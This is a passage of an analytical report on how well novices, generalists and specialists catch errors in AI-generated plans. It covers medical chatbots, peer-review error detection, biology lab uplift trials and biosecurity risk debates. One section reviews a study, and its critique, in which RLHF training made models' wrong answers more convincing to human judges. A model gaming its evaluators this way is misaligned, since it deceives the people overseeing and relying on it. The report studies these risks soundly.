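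These conversations took place in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking users for the information they need. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap. The study shows that testing a model alone can overstate what a team will achieve as well as understate it. Replacing the human participants with simulated ones doesn't solve the problem. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and it did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

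### Training on approval

Training a model on people's ratings can make its errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's ratings of a model's answers, trains a second model to predict those ratings, and then trains the first model to produce answers that score well. These can include wrong answers that sound right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often. The share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of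 the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

For a while people cited this as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the scoring model never saw the passage, so it could reward answers for being convincing but not for being correct. The model in training saw so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When they fixed these problems in one version of the reading task, and also used a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gamed its scores.

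The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They object that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their review did not repeat the part with human judges, so it does not show how readers would respond to properly trained models. It also gives no reason to doubt that the original judges accepted wrong answers.

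The original study is therefore poor evidence about how developers' training affects models, but it still shows what happens when wrong answers become more convincing. The judges were as careful with the trained model's answers as with the untrained model's. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Someone with a real stake in a plan could spend weeks on it, and the study doesn't show how much that would help.

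### Fluency, confidence and detail

Readers who lack the knowledge to judge a text fall back on how it looks. In the study by Wen et al., one judge accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. A participant in the medical study explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". He et al. suspect that the plans in their study persuaded people because they had a clear, logical structure that covered most of what the task asked for.

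Judging writing by its fluency and detail used to work reasonably well, because someone who could write a fluent and detailed laboratory protocol had usually spent time in a laboratory. Similarly, spelling mistakes in a letter claiming to be from a bank were a good sign of fraud when fraudsters spelled badly. Language models write fluently about everything, so fluency no longer distinguishes people who know a subject from those who don't, and it doesn't distinguish a model's sound plans from its flawed ones.

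A visible mistake, such as a contradiction, is good reason to distrust a plan, but finding none is weaker evidence that the plan is sound than it seems. Before training, Wen and colleagues' reading model would sometimes start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, and judges caught this easily. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Wrong programs written after training also contained fewer of the common slips that judges looked for first. They were harder to read too, so judges tended to run a few simple tests, which the programs often passed.

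A confident tone is an unreliable sign that a model is right, because models can also sound confident when they are wrong. Park and colleagues varied the wording of models' reasoning and found that readers reported errors in 50.4% of cases when it hedged with words like "might" and in 40.5% when it used words like "definitely". These averages seem to include sound reasoning, so part of the difference may be that fewer people raised false alarms when the wording was confident. Still, the effect was largest for omissions, where readers had the least other evidence to judge by. Tone made almost no difference to how much readers said they trusted the system, so they may not realize that it affects how carefully they read.

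Detail can make a plan's flaws easier or harder to notice. A plan that cites a source for every claim gives a careful reader many things to look up, and one invented source is a good reason to distrust the rest. The same sources make the plan more convincing to a reader who doesn't check them. Some participants in He and colleagues' study complained that the plans were too detailed, and people who feel this way are unlikely to go through every step.

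A user can also test the model on something they already know, as the participant who held back information did. The gardener with the tomato trial could leave out that half his greenhouse is in shade and see whether the model's questions cover light. If they don't, he has reason to doubt the whole plan. But he can only set this test because he knows that light matters.

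## How well do specialists find flaws by reading alone?

A plant scientist who read the tomato plan would immediately ask about the light. She could have designed the trial herself, so if she missed a flaw, it would not be because she didn't know the field. How well specialists like her do is a rough upper limit on what people can find by reading. When they overlook a flaw, users with less training probably will too, unless they have much more time or care much more about the result.

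The best evidence about specialists comes from medicine. Before publishing a study, a medical journal usually sends the manuscript to outside experts, called peer reviewers, who look for faults in the study's design and reporting. The study is already finished, so the manuscript isn't quite a plan, but judging the design of a finished trial involves much the same questions as judging a proposed one.

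### Errors planted in medical papers

Researchers test peer reviewers by deliberately putting errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers mention. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

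In the same year, Baxt and colleagues gave the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal an invented paper with ten major errors. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger test at the BMJ, a British medical journal. About 600 reviewers agreed to judge three papers over several months. The papers described randomized trials of ways to organize clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper. Reviewers had three weeks per paper and knew the papers were part of a study.

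The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. Still, 70% of those who went on to complete at least one more review recommended rejecting it, as did 58% of those who dropped out. Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right verdict for papers this poor. Many reviewers could therefore tell that the paper was bad without finding most of its major errors.

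A reviewer who has a 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors, independently of the others, has a 95% chance of catching at least one but only about one chance in 70,000 of catching them all. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors real reviewers caught in the first paper. Chance alone would produce about 1.4, so some reviewers must have been more skilled or more thorough than others.

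A journal editor needs to find only one serious error to reject a paper, but someone who wants to carry out a plan needs to find every serious error in it.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) examines individual errors. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomization, meaning that something other than chance influenced which patients got which treatment. This is the fault in the tomato trial, and one of the first things anyone learns to check in a medical study. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors related to a study's context.

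Specialists also seem to find it hard to notice missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. A reporting deficiency is typically information the paper should have included but didn't. The papers and reviewers were different, so this figure is only loosely comparable with the 29%, but it fits what Park and colleagues found when ordinary readers looked for missing premises.

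### Did the reviewers just stop looking?

The counts may understate what reviewers can find. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from an eight-error test at the BMJ described doing this. The reviewer had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted.

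Stopping early can't explain the whole result, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than the others. These reviewers matter most here, because people go ahead with a plan when they think it is basically sound.

The BMJ experiment also tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months later, the untrained group had improved to 2.71, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how well the reviewers had done at the start.

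Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A short lesson did help Kruger and Dunning's weaker logicians, but logic puzzles need only a few rules, which people can learn in a day. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics did better, though those reviewers may have differed in other ways too.

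Training had a more lasting effect on verdicts. On the third paper, 91% of the reviewers who had studied at home recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Every paper in the experiment deserved rejection, so the higher rate could mean that training made reviewers better at judging papers or only that it made them harsher. None of these experiments included a sound paper, which could have helped distinguish the two.

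Godlee and colleagues' results also suggest that verdicts depend on more than the errors a reviewer finds. Reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper noticed about as many weaknesses as those who did, yet their odds of recommending rejection were only half as high. (The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero.)

### One mistake in a laboratory protocol

The task in Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024) is easier. For each item, the reader has to find a planted mistake that would make an ordinary biology protocol fail. Human experts found the mistake 38.4% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). These experts were graduate students, because Ivanov couldn't afford more senior scientists.

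The same document reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 47% when developers accessed it directly and 44% in the web version. The company called this superhuman, although the model missed more than half of the mistakes. Its successor, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 37.0%, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects test results. By April 2026 xAI had stopped reporting BioLP-bench results. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) instead uses ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test in which the reader has to work out why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI has used an open-ended version, in which readers write their own answers.

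| Test | What the reader has to do | Experts | A model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtocolQA | Choose the right answer about a failed experiment | 79% | 79% (Grok 4.20) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Write the answer without seeing any options | 54% | 43.8% (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake in a protocol | 38.4% | 47% (Grok 4) |

Experts did worse as the tests gave them less help. Part of the difference may be because different people took the tests, or because BioLP-bench contains harder mistakes. But the format plausibly matters a great deal too. A reader answering a multiple-choice question already knows that something went wrong and has only a few explanations to choose from, which is like having someone else point out the flaw. Models' results can also depend on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored close to the human result on both, with 81% on ProtocolQA and 36% on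 BioLP-bench, but two models with similar ProtocolQA scores can differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench.

Someone reading an AI model's plan gets no list of options and doesn't know whether the plan contains a mistake. The 38% figure may therefore overestimate how often graduate students would find a flaw in ordinary use, though it may be too low for scientists who use a particular technique every week. Similarly, xAI thinks the human results in its 2026 tests probably understate what people with experience of the exact subject can do.

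Planted mistakes also make the problem simpler than it is in a working laboratory. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, describes how scientists get a published protocol to work by repeated trial and error, adjusting it to their own instruments and supplies. Because a protocol that works in one laboratory can fail in another, a specialist reading it can tell whether it looks reasonable, but may need to know which laboratory will use it to tell whether it will work.

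### Chemists comparing synthesis routes

Chemists plan many syntheses backwards. They start with the molecule they want, work out which simpler molecules could produce it, and repeat this until they reach ingredients they can buy. Programs have attempted this since the 1960s, but chemists complained that the plans often contained steps they could immediately see were unreasonable. Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017), in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*, trained a program on about 12 million published reactions and tested whether chemists would still object.

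Forty-five graduate-level organic chemists in China and Germany compared pairs of synthesis routes to nine drug-like molecules. One route in each pair came from the scientific literature and the other from an AI program, and both had the same number of steps. Neither the chemists nor the people running the test knew which was which. The chemists were asked which route they preferred, taking plausibility into account, and they chose the program's route 57% of the time.

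Segler and colleagues concluded that chemists could no longer distinguish computer-generated routes from real ones. But they had asked the chemists which routes they preferred, and people can recognize a computer's work and still prefer it. A bigger problem is that the study didn't test the program's routes in a laboratory, whereas other chemists had already reported that the published routes worked. A result close to 50% could have occurred if all of the program's routes would have worked, since there would have been no critical flaws to find and the choice would have been a matter of taste. It could also have occurred if half of them would have failed and the chemists overlooked many flaws.

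The experiment therefore shows that the program's routes were plausible to specialists, but not that they were correct. Specialists comparing two routes on paper may prefer the untested one even if it has a flaw they can't find by reading.

Spotting flaws is particularly hard for chemists because the literature they learn from rarely reports failed reactions. Segler and colleagues found so few that they had to generate 100 million artificial failures to train the part of their program that rejects unworkable steps. A familiar type of reaction can also fail on a new molecule. Segler and colleagues write that predicting when this will happen is challenging even for the best chemists, who may spend hours searching the literature for a single step.

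Chemists did notice cruder mistakes. In a second test, they compared the program's routes with those of a simpler program that used the same reaction rules but could not screen out unlikely steps. They preferred the better program's routes 68.2% of the time, which Segler and colleagues attributed to those routes having fewer unreasonable steps. So the specialists could partly tell a good program from a bad one, but they did not favor routes that chemists had actually carried out.

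Segler's program could not handle natural products, which are molecules that living things make and are often much more complicated than typical drugs. In 2020 Mikulak-Klucznik and colleagues reported a program that could. In a blind test, specialists mostly could not tell its routes from published ones. The team then tried three of the program's routes to natural products in the laboratory, and all three worked. These syntheses are better evidence than chemists' opinions that a computer's plausible routes can also be correct. They show little about how often such routes are correct, because even if half of them failed, three out of three would work one time in eight.

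### The error rate of expert graders

AI developers often ask specialists to grade their models' plans, and those specialists face the same difficulties as peer reviewers and chemists. Any count of critical failures, such as the one in Anthropic's February report, depends on the graders' judgment. Graders can miss real flaws or object to steps that would have worked.

These two mistakes have opposite effects on an inability argument. A missed flaw makes the model look more capable than it is, which may lead the developer to add unnecessary protections. A false alarm makes the model look weaker, and the developer could release a dangerous model in the belief that its plans don't work.

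Graders who miss most flaws can still overcount them, because they may also object to sound steps. Suppose a plan has thirty steps, two of which contain a critical flaw. A grader catches 30% of the real flaws, about the same share as the BMJ reviewers, and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound steps. On average, this grader will report 0.6 real flaws and 2.8 false ones, for a total of 3.4 when the plan has only two. The 10% is an invented figure, because the studies of peer review didn't measure false alarms.

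Adding graders can reduce either missed flaws or false alarms, but it increases the other. If three such graders work independently and the developer counts as flawed every step that any of them objects to, they will catch 66% of the real flaws but also wrongly flag 27% of the sound steps. If the developer counts only steps that at least two of them object to, false alarms fall to about 3% of sound steps, but the graders catch only 22% of the real flaws. Specialists with the same training probably miss the same things, so extra graders will help less than these figures suggest.

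Giving graders a list of what to look for makes them more consistent. In the BMJ experiment, two researchers counted how many of the planted errors each review mentioned, and their counts agreed very closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). When two editors rated the overall quality of the same reviews, agreement was only 0.65. A detailed marking scheme gives graders a similar list, but it can't include flaws that its author didn't think of. If it describes only one way of reaching the goal, graders may also mark down a different way that would work.

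A developer could measure both error rates by mixing harmless test plans in with the plans it gives graders. Some would contain planted flaws, as in the medical experiments, and others would be plans people had already carried out successfully. If the developer in the example knew that its grader caught 30% of flaws and objected to 10% of sound steps, it could calculate that an average of 3.4 reported failures corresponded to two real ones.

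## Do novices notice when laboratory advice is wrong?

Many inability arguments are about novices, people with little or no training in the field. Unlike expert graders, novices don't know what a working protocol looks like.

In early 2025, language models began to beat biologists on written tests of practical knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with complicated virology protocols, even on questions from their own specialties. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, a senior author on a large laboratory trial explains that it was still unclear whether such a model could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

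### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though about half were from biological fields.

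The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Before participants were assigned to groups, they all had four hours of training in using language models, which covered how to guard against made-up answers.

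Participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no protocol, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

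Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the forecasters they surveyed expected 27% and 12%. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses only "some confidence there was not a large effect" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

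The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Language models could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, but the estimated probability that they helped was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

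The models helped most clearly with growing cells. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people in the model group completed every step except the last step of molecular cloning, the task where the models' advice was worst.

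### Signs that users noticed

Participants' transcripts help explain this difference. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

We'd expect this if people acted on the models' advice without checking it well. But the internet group did about equally well without the models, so the bad advice doesn't seem to have left users worse off at this stage. The users may have corrected some of it, or the internet group may have made as many mistakes of its own.

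Using the models more didn't clearly help either. Some participants barely used them, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't show that participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. The researchers could examine the link between use and success only for growing cells, where the advice was relatively good, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. The estimate was also imprecise, and people who are struggling may ask more questions.

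The best sign that novices noticed a problem is that, between the second and eighth weeks, those who had models came to think the models helped them less. Over the same period, the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so disappointment with hard tasks probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

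Losing trust in a model is a weak form of recognition, like that of the neighbour in the tomato example, who senses only that something is wrong.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize wrong or incomplete answers, or to know what to ask next, and that this could explain why models seem to help trained researchers more. But they also suggest that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, though a photo can show details a beginner wouldn't think to describe. The trial couldn't separate these explanations.

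Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller, with ten participants or fewer by Hong and colleagues' count. In one pilot, employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a basic procedure using either a reasoning model or only the internet. Researchers can use groups that small to plan a larger trial, but not to measure how often people catch bad advice.

### The wrong materials until the end

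In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The paper, a joint project of the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research organization RAND, concludes that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that this may explain part of the disappointing result.

The analysis focused on a part of the cloning task that required no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and decide how to join them, which they could do at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model to give correct advice if users provided enough context.

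In the original trial data, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as if most of the others had failed because of poor laboratory technique.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

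| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
| --- | --- |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right ones, sometimes among others | 56 |
| Used the right ones in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

23 people had the right materials available but used the wrong ones in their last attempt. They had spent weeks in the laboratory and could have compared answers from several models or searched the internet. This suggests that many novices couldn't recognize the right choice even among options they had picked out themselves.

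The notebooks don't show why people chose wrongly. Some may have trusted a bad recommendation, while others may have doubted it but had no better information. Someone may also have used the right materials at first, failed because of a laboratory mistake, and then wrongly blamed the materials. That person would count as having chosen wrongly, even if the original advice was good.

Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded. If the other 31 had also started from a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right approach may have been more capable in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that there is no way to know how many of the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway.

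They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The older models were also much more sensitive to poorly written requests. This matters for novices, who often don't know which details to include, like the patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study. A newer model could therefore help novices more even if they were no better at noticing errors.

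Wei's "verifier's law" would predict this improvement, since Rodriguez and colleagues chose this part of the task partly because its outcomes were relatively easy to verify.

### Novices who did worse than their models

On written and computer-based tasks, models helped novices far more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and film, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer computer tasks, usually one each, with or without models.

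In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts using the internet scored 22.2%, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90. The scores are low partly because each question lists several statements and participants have to identify exactly which are true. Someone guessing at random would get a question with four statements right about 6% of the time, and questions with more statements less often, so the novices without models may have done little better than guessing.

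Despite these gains, novices often scored lower than the models did alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

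On the molecular biology test, someone who copied every answer from a model that was right 49.2% of the time would have scored 49.2%. The novices scored about half that, so they must have lost the equivalent of about half the model's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its wrong ones.

In the medical study, much of the loss occurred because users described their symptoms incompletely. That explanation is less likely here because participants had the full question in writing and could give it to the model. Some may have used weaker models or worded their requests poorly, but participants probably also rejected correct answers, or picked the wrong one when models disagreed.

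Among the participants, 83.1% tried to verify the models' output, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. But those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants would have scored higher if they had doubted the models less, or had doubted the answers that were wrong.

The one clear exception in the table is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may improve on a model's answers to open-ended questions, but this result is weak evidence that novices can do so. A few participants found questions from the exam posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The test also had only 18 questions, each answered by one participant.

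### Why doubting a model can lower the score

A low score doesn't prove that novices can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 general knowledge questions correctly, and its user would answer only 5 correctly alone. If the user copies every answer, they score 60.

Suppose the user rejects 30 of the model's answers at random and replaces them with their own. They keep 42 of the model's correct answers and get one or two of the replacements right, for a total of about 44.

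A more perceptive user rejects 24 of the 40 wrong answers and only 18 of the 60 right ones. This user can spot mistakes but also scores about 44, because noticing an error raises the score only if the user can correct it, and their replacements are nearly always wrong.

The result changes if both users can replace rejected answers with answers from another source that is also right 60% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes. The user who rejects answers at random scores 60, while the perceptive user scores about 67. A user with some ability to recognize errors can benefit much more from a model when they can also consult another source. Zhang and colleagues' participants did have several models, but the models may have shared many mistakes, and about half of the participants were unsure how to interpret the differences between the models.

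Researchers would have to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong and record what the user did with it to measure recognition directly. If users rejected 40% of wrong advice and 40% of right advice, they would have no ability to tell the two apart, however sceptical they seemed. Neither trial reported this comparison. Zhang and colleagues' finding that deference was associated with better scores doesn't easily apply to plans, because accepting one critical flaw ruins the whole plan, while a wrong answer on a test affects only one question.

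### How confident the novices were

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were. Those with models were more confident throughout the tasks than those without, and both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%.

Novices with models judged their own answers no worse than novices without them. At moderate and high confidence, they were somewhat better calibrated, because their accuracy had risen along with their confidence. But when they felt certain, they were still wrong more than half the time, and people who feel certain have little reason to recheck their answers. The strict scoring may exaggerate the problem on some tests, since a participant who misjudged one of several statements got the whole question wrong.

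Novices who already had a good source also got little or no benefit from models. In a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them 58.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scores of people with models fell slightly as they spent longer on the task. This might mean that they second-guessed correct answers and abandoned them, but the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help.

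Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal. A user can recognize a refusal immediately and look for help elsewhere, but a misleading answer can make them more confident while they waste time on it. Their experiment didn't compare the two approaches directly. The suggestion also depends on users not noticing the error, and the participants who tried to verify what they read might have caught some errors.

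### Is the barrier in the hands or in the head?

The results have added to a dispute about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship, and that reading cannot replace the muscle memory and sense memory this builds. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), adds that people who need a model's help can't spot its bad advice. Her argument resembles Kruger and Dunning's claim that people who lack a skill also fail to see their own mistakes.

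Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They and their colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience for these estimates:

| Skill | Time a novice needs to learn it |
| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
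| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgment at the bottom of the table is a real barrier, but they argue that people who treat all five skills as one barrier overestimate how much a lack of laboratory experience protects the public. They point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including high-schoolers, compete each year to engineer biological systems. But most of these people presumably had teachers, so they are poor evidence of what a novice can learn alone.

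*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and concludes that models can already guide motivated users through developing biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' results don't directly refute this, because a determined attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks. But they show that people using models had much less success in the laboratory than the models' strong written answers would suggest.

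The trial somewhat supports the view that manual skills are easier to learn than critics claim. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging the cells' health by eye. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that videos can convey at least some of what people usually learn from a mentor.

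Other results suggest that manual skill matters. Only 9 of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, and 17 of the 29 people in the model group who had a workable approach to cloning still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis reduces the share of the overall failure that can be blamed on poor technique, but by no means to zero.

The same analysis gives some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that novices struggle to recognize bad advice. If bad advice was a major cause of failure, users failed to catch enough of it despite having weeks to do so. The finding that 23 people had the right materials but used the wrong ones also supports this view. It is compatible with the SecureBio researchers' view that novices' lack of manual skill offers less protection than people thought.

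Novices may also recognize bad advice more easily when the resulting failure is visible. Jia and colleagues think people can learn to spot common failures, such as contamination, within weeks or months. An unhealthy cell culture often looks wrong, but a tube of incorrectly assembled DNA looks much like any other. This could be one reason novices did much better at growing cells than at cloning, though the cloning task was also harder in other ways.

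Novices' poor judgment protects the public only where models still make mistakes. A benchmark from the company Gamow Labs suggests that the remaining mistakes may be especially hard for novices to catch. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. Biologists checked every task, and the agents' answers were graded on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

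The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. This score could understate their ability, because a different decision might sometimes have worked as well as the laboratory's. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. Choosing well takes the kind of expert judgment that Jia and colleagues say novices need years to develop.

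But a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A partner who knew what to point out could therefore improve an agent's decision without working out the details. A novice would rarely know which hint to give, while a scientist trained in a neighbouring field might.

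## Do trained scientists catch a model's errors outside their own field?

A generalist is someone with research training who works outside the plan's specialty, such as a scientist from a neighbouring field. A microbiologist who has to protect a crop against disease knows how to read a paper and what a control group is for, but may not know which approaches plant scientists have already tried and dropped. Generalists far outnumber specialists in any one subject, so a model that lets generalists do specialists' work would make scarce expertise much less of an obstacle.

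Most of the evidence about generalists comes from Anthropic, which repeatedly gave trained scientists its newest models in 2026 and had experts judge the plans the scientists wrote. The trials were small and designed to measure how much a model helps, so they give only indirect evidence about whether participants notice errors. Participants generally used a helpful-only version of the model, with its refusals removed.

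### Twelve biologists and a model working alone

In April, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared only with selected partners because of its hacking skills. One trial used the same kind of virology task as the February report. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defense had 16 working hours to write a complete protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures.

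| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, with more tools | 5 | 4.0 |

Another six biologists had only the internet, and their protocols were significantly worse than those of the Mythos Preview group.

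The model working alone left 4.0 critical failures per protocol, and biologists working with it left 4.3. If the biologists started from drafts as good as the model's solo drafts, they either removed very few flaws or added about as many as they removed.

But the biologists may have started from worse drafts than the model produced alone. The model had more tools when it worked alone, because Anthropic wanted to see whether a lack of tools was holding the participants back. If the model's answers to the biologists contained seven critical failures on average, the biologists would have removed almost three of them. Checking this would require grading the model's unedited answers from the participants' sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report a count of the failures in those answers.

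The groups were also too small to draw conclusions from a difference of 0.3. The model's five protocols had between three and five critical failures each, and adding two protocols with five failures each would have raised its average to 4.3. Human participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later human groups had three days. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than the group with the older Opus 4.5, which could be due to the deadline, the participants, the model or chance.

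Many flaws survived in the trial. No participant produced a complete protocol, the best one in the Mythos Preview group had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. Biologists may have noticed some of these flaws but been unable to fix them or run out of time, since the count doesn't distinguish those from flaws that nobody saw.

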